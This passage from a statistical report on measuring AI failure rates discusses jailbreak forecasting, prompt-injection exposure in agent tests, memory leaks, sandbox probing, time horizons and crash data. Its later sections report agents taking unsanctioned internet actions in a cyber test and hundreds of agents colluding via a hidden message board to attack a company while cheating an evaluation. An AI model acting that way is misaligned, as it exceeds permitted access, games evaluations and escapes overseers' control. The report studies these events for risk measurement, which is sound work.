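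The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. For many distributions, the far end of such a plot is nearly a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n. In terms of probabilities, the line means

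−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

where C and c come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast applies that factor again at each step:

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
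|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer, even though the worst query in 100,000 would produce a harmful answer about once every 60 attempts.

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over the wider range of test sizes, they report that 72 per cent were within a factor of ten and that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

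The extreme-value fit still did better than a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of the top ten. The simpler method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value fit. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they give a developer false confidence.

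The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, so they don't cover attackers who change their approach after each refusal. The largest extrapolation was three orders of magnitude, while a popular model may answer billions of queries a day. Most of the results also concern one specific harmful sentence, and a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and searched them for a key word. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

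### What unequal queries do to the count

Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the chance of at least one failure when a model answers each of n queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the formula from the first section with a separate probability for each query. They found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability, because many small risks add up. They used 1,000 test queries to forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 20.

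The query can still be a good exposure unit when some queries are riskier than others, because the average failure probability gives the correct expected number of failures if new queries come from the same population. But the average is hard to estimate. Suppose one query in 100,000 gets a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do. The average is 5 in a million, so a million queries should produce five failures. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1 per cent chance of including one of the dangerous ones. If it includes none, it will see no failures, and the 3/n upper bound will be 3 in 1,000. That bound is correct, but it is 600 times the actual average, which is too high to be useful.

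A count of queries alone misstates the risk when someone repeats a query that works. If a query produces a harmful answer 1 time in 60, an attacker who finds it and sends it 100 times has an 81 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A hundred new queries from the same source would carry far less risk. For misuse, an analyst therefore needs to count both how many different queries attackers try and how often they repeat the most effective ones.

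### How the definition of failure changes the count

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability per query. He estimated that probability by sending 90 prompts to several models, 100 times each. The prompts came from a safety benchmark with 18 risk categories. He set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero.

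A second model sorted the replies. Under the strict definition, only harmful replies count as failures. The medium definition adds replies in which the model should have refused but didn't, and the broad one adds gibberish. These are the expected failures per 100,000 queries for two small models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B:

| Definition | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
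| Strict | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Medium | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Broad | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Gemma fails more often than GPT-OSS under every definition, but the factor ranges from 2.5 to 11 even though all three rows use the same exposure unit. Gemma often failed to refuse and almost never wrote gibberish, while GPT-OSS wrote gibberish in about 6 per cent of its replies. A company worried about leaks of dangerous information would use the first row, while one running a customer helpline might prefer the last.

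The figures are per 100,000 risky requests, since every prompt came from a safety benchmark. If only one query in 1,000 on a real service resembles these prompts and the rest never fail, Gemma's strict figure falls from 5,361 to about 5 per 100,000 queries. The risky request is the better unit here, but a forecast also requires an estimate of how often such requests arrive.

Nine thousand replies to 90 prompts also contain less information than 9,000 replies to different prompts. If a model always failed on some prompts and always passed on the others, the 99 replies after the first to each prompt would add nothing. Broadwater treats the replies as independent trials, but he calls this an approximation and warns that it can make the estimates look more certain than they are. Repetition did reveal failures that three replies per prompt had missed, and the share of prompts with no failures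 fell for all four models he compared.

### Runs in which the agent meets the hazard

AI agents can also encounter risky requests in their environment. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or file, hoping that an agent will read and follow it. The instruction can mislead the agent only if the agent opens that page, email or file.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, recorded whether the agent had read text hidden in its tasks. They gave 16 models 618 everyday tasks, such as changing a password, in a simulated set of nine apps that included email, payments and shopping. In the hardest version of each task, they planted up to four hazards. Three were texts for the agent to find: an injected instruction, a message from a contact who wanted to change the user's request, and a request that needed an app outside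 the task. The fourth was an error message that didn't say whether a payment or order had gone through.

Pooling all the runs of the hardest version gives the following results. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Planted text | Agent read it | Failures if read | Failures if not read | Failures in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 53.4% | 20.4% | 0.2% | 11.0% |
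| Message from a contact | 74.2% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 37.2% |
| Request for another app | 59.9% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 17.0% |

Counting every run nearly halves the failure rate for injections, because the agent never saw the injected text in almost half of the runs. Agents can pay the wrong person or write to the wrong app without any prompting, so they sometimes failed without reading the other two texts.

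The rate per run would be much lower in real use. If one run in 1,000 contained an injected instruction, and agents read and followed it as often as in the experiment, there would be one failure in about 9,100 runs. If attackers then injected instructions into ten times as many runs, the rate per run would rise tenfold while the rate per reading stayed at 20.4 per cent. Reading the injected text corresponds to a demand in IEC 61508, and the rate per run combines the demand rate with the probability of failure on demand.

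Dilution can also distort comparisons between models. More capable agents read more of what is around them:

| Model and planted text | Agent read it | Failures if read | Failures in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, message from a contact | 55% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 sol, message from a contact | 95% | 57% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, injected instruction | 44% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, injected instruction | 75% | 19% | 14% |

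GPT-5.6 sol obeyed the contact far more often per run than Qwen3 235B did, but almost equally often per reading. For injections, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in more runs than the smaller Qwen model, but in a smaller share of the runs in which it read the injected text.

The readings aren't interchangeable either. When an injection was the only hazard, agents lost 3.6 per cent of their successes if it came in an email and 24.3 per cent if it came in a text message. Different tasks used different channels, so some of that gap may come from the tasks. In most scenarios, Lia and Dipta also told the agent to look at the user's messages first, which raised the share of runs in which it encountered the injected text. The 53.4 per cent therefore reflects the experiment's design, and the 20.4 per cent is an average over several kinds of attack.

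The ambiguous error reached the agent in every run that contained it, so the number of opportunities equalled the number of runs. When it was the only hazard, agents mishandled it about half the time, either by repeating the action without checking or by failing to repeat one that hadn't gone through. Only 41 per cent of those mistakes caused a payment or other action to take effect twice. In many of the others, the app rejected the duplicate. Roughly one ambiguous error in five therefore led to a duplicated effect, and counting every mishandled error as an accident would overstate the accident rate by more than a factor of two.

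Adding up the risks from several opportunities in one run would also overstate the total. The four hazards lowered the average success rate by amounts that sum to 67 percentage points when each was planted alone, but by only 38 points when all were planted together, because they often spoiled the same tasks.

### Agents that accumulate memory

Many agents keep notes or records from earlier work, so a past task can affect a later one. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary use alone makes such agents less safe. In one of their examples, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about one diabetic patient and months later includes them in a reply to another.

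Plotting failures over time would not answer the question, because the operational profile, discussed in the previous section, can also change over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an agent on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated both with and without memory, while the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached its collapse.

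They therefore kept the test fixed and changed only the memory. After every 200 interactions, they froze the agent's memory and sent it the same 40 requests. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the agent behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something it had stored.

The violation rate generally rose as memory grew. It reached 30 to 50 per cent on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each with memory systems that searched the whole history, but often stayed between 10 and 20 per cent with one that relied on recent items. Shuffling the order of past interactions did not remove the increase, which suggests that their content matters more than their order.

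Al-Tawaha and colleagues included requests that had caused violations in a pilot, so these percentages don't estimate the rate in ordinary use. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but showed the same upward trend. They repeated the experiment with agents that have access to a user's files and passwords, and the rate rose in all seven combinations of model and platform. That test had only 20 requests, so GPT-5.4's rates of 10 per cent on one platform and 30 per cent on the other differ by about four requests.

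If the probability of failure grows with memory, the number of interactions is not enough to predict failures. Suppose the probability at each interaction is one in ten million for every interaction already in memory. An agent that handles 4,000 interactions then has an expected 0.8 violations:

∫₀^4,000 10⁻⁷ × x dx = 10⁻⁷ × 4,000²/2 = 0.8

Two agents that handle 2,000 requests each have an expected 0.4 failures between them, half as many as one agent that handles all 4,000. A valve that corrodes between proof tests behaves the same way. An analyst needs to know how much each agent's memory has accumulated since it was last empty, as well as how many requests the agent receives.

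### Following agents from task to task

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, followed 200 agents, built on nine models, the way medical researchers follow patients. Every agent was given the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order and had a notebook that carried its notes from one task to the next. The main outcome was "probing", which meant going beyond the assignment, for example by looking outside the task folder or trying something the system blocked.

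Jiang and Colditz measured how long an agent had been working by the number of tasks it had completed. They rejected elapsed time because faster models would have had more opportunities to misbehave in the same number of hours. This is a direct argument against using agent-hours to compare models.

Agents probed in 641 of the 3,600 tasks (18 per cent), and the rate stayed between 17 and 19 per cent throughout. Over the same period they became less likely to open unneeded files inside the task folder. The steady rate per task supports using the task as an exposure unit, at least over 18 tasks. It doesn't contradict the memory experiment, because agents there accumulated hundreds or thousands of interactions.

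However, the probing was concentrated in a minority of agents. If every task had carried an independent 18 per cent chance of probing, only about 6 of the 200 agents would have got through all 18 tasks without probing, but 128 did. The other 72 probed in about nine tasks each on average, so the overall average is a poor guide to any one agent. An operator who deploys 200 agents should count agents, and probably models, before counting tasks. Jiang and Colditz don't publish results by model, so it is unclear how much of the clustering comes from differences between the nine models and how much from the separate histories of agents that share a model.

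Probing is also only a warning sign. Listing the contents of another folder counts, although it may harm nobody.

### A constant failure rate per hour of human work

The best-known evidence about failures per hour comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues, compares agents' success rates with the time people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the agent is expected to complete in half of its attempts.

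Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a single number could explain these results: a constant chance of failing for every minute that a human would need. His rationale was that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and that failing at any of them spoils the whole. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success at a task of length t is then

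S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a horizon of one hour would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

Even if Ord's model were correct, it would not give a rate of accidents per agent-hour, because the hours in its formula are hours of human work. Two agents with the same horizon have the same chance of completing a given task, but if one works twice as fast, it fails twice as often per agent-hour. Musa's execution time had a similar weakness. METR also counts any unfinished task as a failure, and most unfinished tasks do no damage.

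The model does make a prediction that METR's data can test. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h

If the failure rate were constant, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios between a quarter and a sixth. For Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, METR's original set of tasks gave a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The agent was much less reliable on short tasks than a constant rate would imply.

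In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard model in which the failure rate can rise or fall with time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here, s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values significantly below 1 for every model, most of them around 0.6 by Ord's account. The value for human workers was lower still, about 0.37.

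On a Weibull curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.32^(1/k). With k at 0.6, that is 0.15, which is closer to the result for Claude Opus 4.5 but still too high. The following table starts from its 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes and shows what different curves imply for higher reliability:

| Success curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
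| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Weibull through both METR figures (k = 0.48) | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
| Log-logistic through both METR figures | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

METR uses the log-logistic curve. The last two rows agree exactly at 50 and 80 per cent but differ by almost a factor of three at 99 per cent. Ord reports that the fitted curves differ by a factor of 20 and calls the 99 per cent horizons "deeply uncertain". Safety work usually concerns failure rates well below 1 per cent, so METR's horizons are of little use for it.

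Ord was also puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar k to other models, since its unusually large gap between the two horizons had led him to expect an unusually low k. He suspects noise, because there is little data for any single model.

### Why the pooled rate seems to fall

The gap could come from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, as well as from a failure rate that falls within each task. For example, an agent might fail at a constant rate in every task, but with a half-life of one hour in half of the tasks and 100 hours in the other half. Its 50 per cent horizon would be 4.9 hours and its 80 per cent horizon 44 minutes. The ratio is 0.15, the same as for a Weibull curve with k at 0.6, although the failure rate never falls during any task. Nearly all the failures on short tasks come from the difficult half. The agent has almost no chance of completing long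 tasks in that half, so its remaining successes come from tasks in which its failure rate is low.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this. If success follows METR's log-logistic curve and the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce the curve exactly. Tasks with rising failure rates could also produce it. The ratio of 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore rules out a single half-life for all tasks, but not a constant failure rate within each task. Ord had mentioned the effect of averaging in a footnote to his original paper.

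Running the same task several times can help separate these explanations. If an agent has a constant failure rate λ in a task, it succeeds in one run of length t with probability e^(−λt) and in both of two runs with probability e^(−2λt), which is also its chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. This equality holds for every λ, so it still holds on average across easy and hard tasks, provided that the short and long tasks have the same mix of failure rates. Two short successes are more likely than one long success if the failure rate rises during a task, and less likely if it falls.

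By this test, the 50 per cent horizon for succeeding in all of four runs should be one quarter as long as the horizon for succeeding in a single run. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026) that found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter in METR's older and newer task sets. Zhao's own estimates are consistent with this finding. For the five frontier models in the older set, he could reject a constant or falling average failure rate, the opposite of what Ord concluded from the Weibull fits. In the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

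Zhao doesn't claim that failure rates really rise. A server fault can make runs launched together all fail, which inflates their agreement, so he compared runs from different batches. A larger problem is that the time a task takes a human may be a poor guide to its difficulty for an AI. If the agent can always do some two-hour tasks and never do others, repeated runs of the same task will agree whatever happens during each one. In another analysis that Zhao cites, repeated runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

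Repeated runs of the same task also tended to have the same outcome in Lia and Dipta's data. With every hazard present, GPT-5.6 sol succeeded in 29.5 per cent of its runs. Four independent attempts at that rate would include at least one success 75 per cent of the time, but the model succeeded at least once in four attempts on only 44 per cent of tasks. Ten runs of one task are therefore weaker evidence than single runs of ten different tasks.

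The cause of the gap affects whether an analyst can count hours alone. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes and a constant failure rate has a 24 per cent chance of completing ten hours of human work without a failure, whether the work is one long task or ten short ones. If the failure rate really falls during each task, with k at 0.6, the chance is 34 per cent for one ten-hour task but 7 per cent for ten one-hour tasks, because every new start brings back the high initial risk. The analyst would then need to count starts as well as hours, as with the motor-driven pump. Finding the cause would take experiments that give agents the same task at several lengths, and METR's data include none.

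## Usage and incident records from deployed systems

Automated cars have the longest public failure record of any deployed AI system. Carmakers assign ISO 26262 exposure classes before a car is on the road, whereas mileage records come from actual driving. Still, calculating crashes per mile has proved harder than it sounds.

### Disengagements, crashes and miles

California required companies that tested automated cars on its public roads to report their test mileage and their disengagements, occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the ratio of these two figures can't be used to rank companies by reliability, because each company chose its own routes, vehicles and testing strategy. The reports also left out simulation, private roads and some driving outside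 California.

Suppose one company has a disengagement every 20,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and another has one every 5,000 miles in a city centre. The second company may have the better system, since a city mile has more junctions and cyclists. It may also have more cautious safety drivers, who take over earlier, which makes the tests safer but raises the disengagement rate.

A crash is closer to actual harm. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires companies to report qualifying crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. But the agency does not adjust these counts for mileage, so a company with ten times as many equally safe cars would report about ten times as many crashes. Lin and colleagues add that several reports may describe the same crash, and that some companies have better access to crash information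 than others.

Companies that operate automated vehicles have the mileage records, and Waymo was early to publish its own. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact, actual or simulated, in more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix. The simulated contacts are estimates of what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. The simulations make disengagements more informative, because a takeover that prevented no contact no longer counts as a failure.

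Crash rates per mile are imprecise when a fleet has driven few miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared human ride-hail drivers, supervised automated cars and driverless cars in San Francisco, and found rates from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles. One of the driverless fleets, Cruise's commercial service, had driven only about a quarter of a million miles. A fleet that had 15 crashes in that distance would have a rate of about 60 per million miles, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 34 to 99 from chance alone.

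Kusano and colleagues (2024) had much more data and compared 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with benchmarks for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the result as an 80 per cent lower rate of crashes with any reported injury and a 55 per cent lower rate of crashes reported to the police. Both figures use the same miles, so they differ only because they define failure differently. A follow-up extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Another study counted third-party insurance claims instead of crash reports and also found large reductions. Claims are useful supporting evidence because injured parties have their own reasons to make them, whatever the operator reports.

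Kusano and colleagues compared crashed-vehicle rates rather than crash rates. If two cars collide after all the cars in an area have driven two million miles between them, there has been one crash per two million vehicle miles but one crashed vehicle per million. An operator that counts the crashes of its own cars gets a crashed-vehicle rate. Comparing that with a crash rate for all cars would, in this example, make the automated cars look twice as dangerous as they are.

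These studies provide much less evidence about deaths. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million vehicle miles. By the 3/n rule, an operator would need about 300 million miles without a death to show at 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher. Lin and colleagues also estimate that assessing rare, severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. They note that a comparison holds only for the places, roads and conditions it covers, and that the organisation with the best data usually has an interest in the result. They still accept operators' involvement, since nobody else has the mileage, but want them to disclose their definitions and benchmarks so that others can check the work.

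When mileage is missing, researchers can compare types of crash instead. One such method, quasi-induced exposure, typically uses crashes that a car did little to cause, such as being hit from behind, to estimate how much the car was on the road. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* applies this method to driverless cars. The estimate is misleading if automated cars brake in ways that make other drivers hit them more often, because the rates of their other crashes will then look too low.

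The mix of crashes also can't show whether the total has gone up or down. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 40 of them at intersections. An automated fleet that has 45 crashes over the same distance, 8 of them at intersections, has cut the intersection share from 40 to 18 per cent. A fleet that has 200 crashes over that distance, 36 of them at intersections, has the same 18 per cent share but crashes twice as often as the human drivers.

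### Incident databases without a denominator

General AI has no equivalent of a mileage record. Its best-known failure record, the public AI Incident Database, relies mostly on news coverage and held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a rise in the count can come from more failures per use, more use or more reporting.

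Abraham and colleagues tested the database on automated cars, because California requires companies to report every collision in testing within ten days. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions, and the correlation between the two series was only 0.12. They also sorted each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated". The two sources agreed on the phase in 15 per cent of months, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. The exact figures may need correcting, since the study describes January 2019 to February 2025 as 85 months when it is 74, but news coverage was clearly a poor guide to the number of collisions.

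The database's incident count stayed flat, but dividing it by California's automated mileage gave a rate that fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than more danger per mile, explains the number of incidents. The evidence is weak, because a trend of that size would arise by chance about 27 per cent of the time if the true rate were constant. The mileage may also be incomplete. Lin and colleagues note that California has had different reporting rules for testing and commercial service. If the total omits a growing number of commercial miles, the real rate fell faster than the calculated one.

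Nobody records how many deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) people make. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of "stars" users had given to eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months, so 1,000 stars from January 2022 count as 500 in January 2024. After adjusting for stars and for public interest, as measured by Google searches, they found a lasting rise in incidents from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged.

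That finding held when Abraham and colleagues changed the half-life to 6 or 12 months, but this doesn't test whether stars follow usage. Someone who stars a project may never run it or may make thousands of fakes with it, and stars don't cover commercial services. Abraham and colleagues accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

A catalogue dedicated to agents has the same gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 candidate events from 2022 to 2026 and merged duplicates to get 487 records. A record can cover a single mistake or a campaign with many victims. Real harm occurred in 184 records, or 38 per cent, but that share depends mainly on where the records came from. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, compared with 5 of the 285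 records of vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same rate of harm, the overall share would have dropped to 24 per cent without any change in how agents behave.

### A usage index that grew faster than incidents

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. Their incident index combines public incidents from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as content reports and banned accounts. Their usage index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens served by all providers, and business spending on access to AI models. They give spending double weight because the other series mostly reflect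 consumer use.

They scaled each series to its 2023 value and averaged them. By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.3 times. The ratio of incidents to usage had therefore fallen by about 80 per cent. Trout and colleagues also compared some of the series in pairs:

| Incidents | Usage | Period | Final ratio (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
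| Combined index | Combined index | 2023–2025 | 20% |
| Public incidents | Business spending | 2023–2025 | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending | 2023–2025 | 12.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 87.5% |

The last row, the only comparison within one company, shows a fall of 12.5 per cent in a year, while the combined ratio fell by an average of 56 per cent a year. Neither figure is a good measure of harm per use. A company that gets better at detecting abuse will take more moderation actions even if abuse per message is falling, and newspapers may stop covering AI failures as they become routine.

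Trout and colleagues tested their result by leaving out one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions, so the trend doesn't depend on any single source. The size of the fall is less certain. Leaving out public incidents raises the incident index from 3.8 to 5.9, but if the index were a plain average of four series, removing one could raise it by at most a third, to about 5. Gaps in the 2023 data, which they acknowledge, probably distort the index.

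Trout and colleagues call the conclusion "directional but not definitive" and give other reasons for doubt. Three annual values are too few to establish a statistical trend, and the incident index mixes actual harm with prevented harm and unproven legal claims. Most of the usage data concerns consumers, while the report is about business agents. Reasoning models also write many more tokens for the same task, and Google's token count includes the AI in its search engine.

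The usage index also can't serve as an exposure unit in a forecast. An average of users, tokens and dollars has no unit, so an insurer can't multiply it by a failure probability to get an expected number of accidents.

### Tool calls, sessions and irreversible actions

Developers can count agents' actions much more directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. In a tool call, an agent uses something outside the model, for example to run code or send a message. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call. About 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a human in some way.

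An irreversible share of 0.8 per cent is one call in 125, or about 8,000 in the sample. This is the closest published figure to a count of consequential actions, but a small error rate could change it a lot. If Claude wrongly marked one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, those mistakes would make up about 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, and found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. Anthropic also couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones, and many of the riskiest-looking calls were probably security tests.

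The 0.8 per cent is also a share of calls, not of runs. Anthropic can't reliably link customers' calls into sessions, and agents that make many calls are overrepresented in a random sample of calls. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 calls per run, an email agent makes two, and each takes one irreversible action per run. With equal numbers of runs, about 1 per cent of calls are irreversible, but every run includes an irreversible action. A switch from coding to email work would leave the number of irreversible actions per run unchanged but greatly increase their share of calls.

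Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, and has measured how long turns last, from when Claude starts working to when it stops. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns took over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. These times aren't agent-hours, because an agent can hand work to several subagents that run at the same time. They also depend on the model's speed, and one fast mode generates text 2.5 times as fast.

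A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users average 20 hours a week with the tool. This figure also differs from agent-hours, since a user may spend much of that time reading and typing while the agent waits.

Human supervision also varies with the type of work and the user's experience. On the public interface, 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent for complex ones. Experienced Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in over 40 per cent of sessions, about twice the share among new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. The chance that an error causes harm may therefore differ across the data. These studies describe exposure in far more detail than the incident databases do, but they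 don't count the resulting accidents. Dividing public incidents by Anthropic's tool calls would combine failures from all developers with a sample of usage from one.

### 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs

Test operators can record both the failures and the opportunities. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during a cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, there were 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs:

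| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 | 122 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Share of runs | 21% | 2.9% | 0% | 8.2% |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| Actions per run | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.16 |

The overall 8.2 per cent depends on how many runs each model got. If AISI had used Mythos 5 in all 122 runs and it had behaved the same way, about 26 runs would have been affected instead of 10. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them. By the formula for failure-free testing, that shows only that the rate across those models was probably below 6.6 per cent.

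The actions were also clustered. If 19 independent actions had been spread at random over 122 runs, about 18 runs would have included at least one. AISI says the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and mostly came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The runs weren't fully independent either, because later agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online.

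Clustering doesn't change the average of 0.16 actions per run, but it makes that average less certain. Suppose separate lines of activity arise independently, and line i contains mᵢ actions. The standard error of the total, as a fraction of the total, is then approximately

relative standard error = √(Σmᵢ²) / Σmᵢ

With 19 separate actions, this is √19/19, or 23 per cent. If the actions came from ten lines of equal size, it is 32 per cent. If one line produced 13 of them and the other six were separate (an invented split, since AISI's summary gives no such breakdown), it is 70 per cent. In that case, the 19 actions give about as much information about the rate as two independent ones.

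Kumar and colleagues found a similar effect in their registry. They recorded real harm in 81 (24 per cent) of the 336 cases in which a generative AI agent had acted. Treating the records as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of 20 to 29 per cent. When they resampled records from the same website together, the interval widened to 15 to 38 per cent, about as wide as 50 independent records would give. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those involved real harm.

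AISI's figures are also specific to its test. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within the rules. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it plans an independent review by METR. It has found no resulting real-world harm, so the count of 19 covers unsanctioned actions rather than accidents.

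### One attack by 700 agents

In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber evaluation. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously thought one or two agents were responsible, and OpenAI called METR's figure accurate. METR's finding therefore raised the count of agents involved in the attack by a factor of several hundred, while the count of attacks stayed at one.

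Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58 per cent, but an agent working alone doesn't necessarily have a 58 per cent chance of attacking a company. These agents shared ideas and recruited each other, although OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, METR's partner in the investigation, describes the attack as an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on the evaluation.

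The uncertainty depends on how strongly the agents' behaviour was correlated. Survey statisticians use the following formula for n members of one group, where ρ is the correlation between any two members:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,200 agents, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of agents | 95% margin around 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | ±3 percentage points |
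| 0.01 | 92 | ±10 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 10 | ±31 percentage points |
| 1 | 1 | No useful estimate |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between two agents, but with it, 1,200 agents would provide only as much information as 92 independent ones. This incident alone isn't enough to estimate the correlation, because all the agents shared one message board. Estimating it would take several groups of agents that can't contact each other, such as groups from repeated evaluations.

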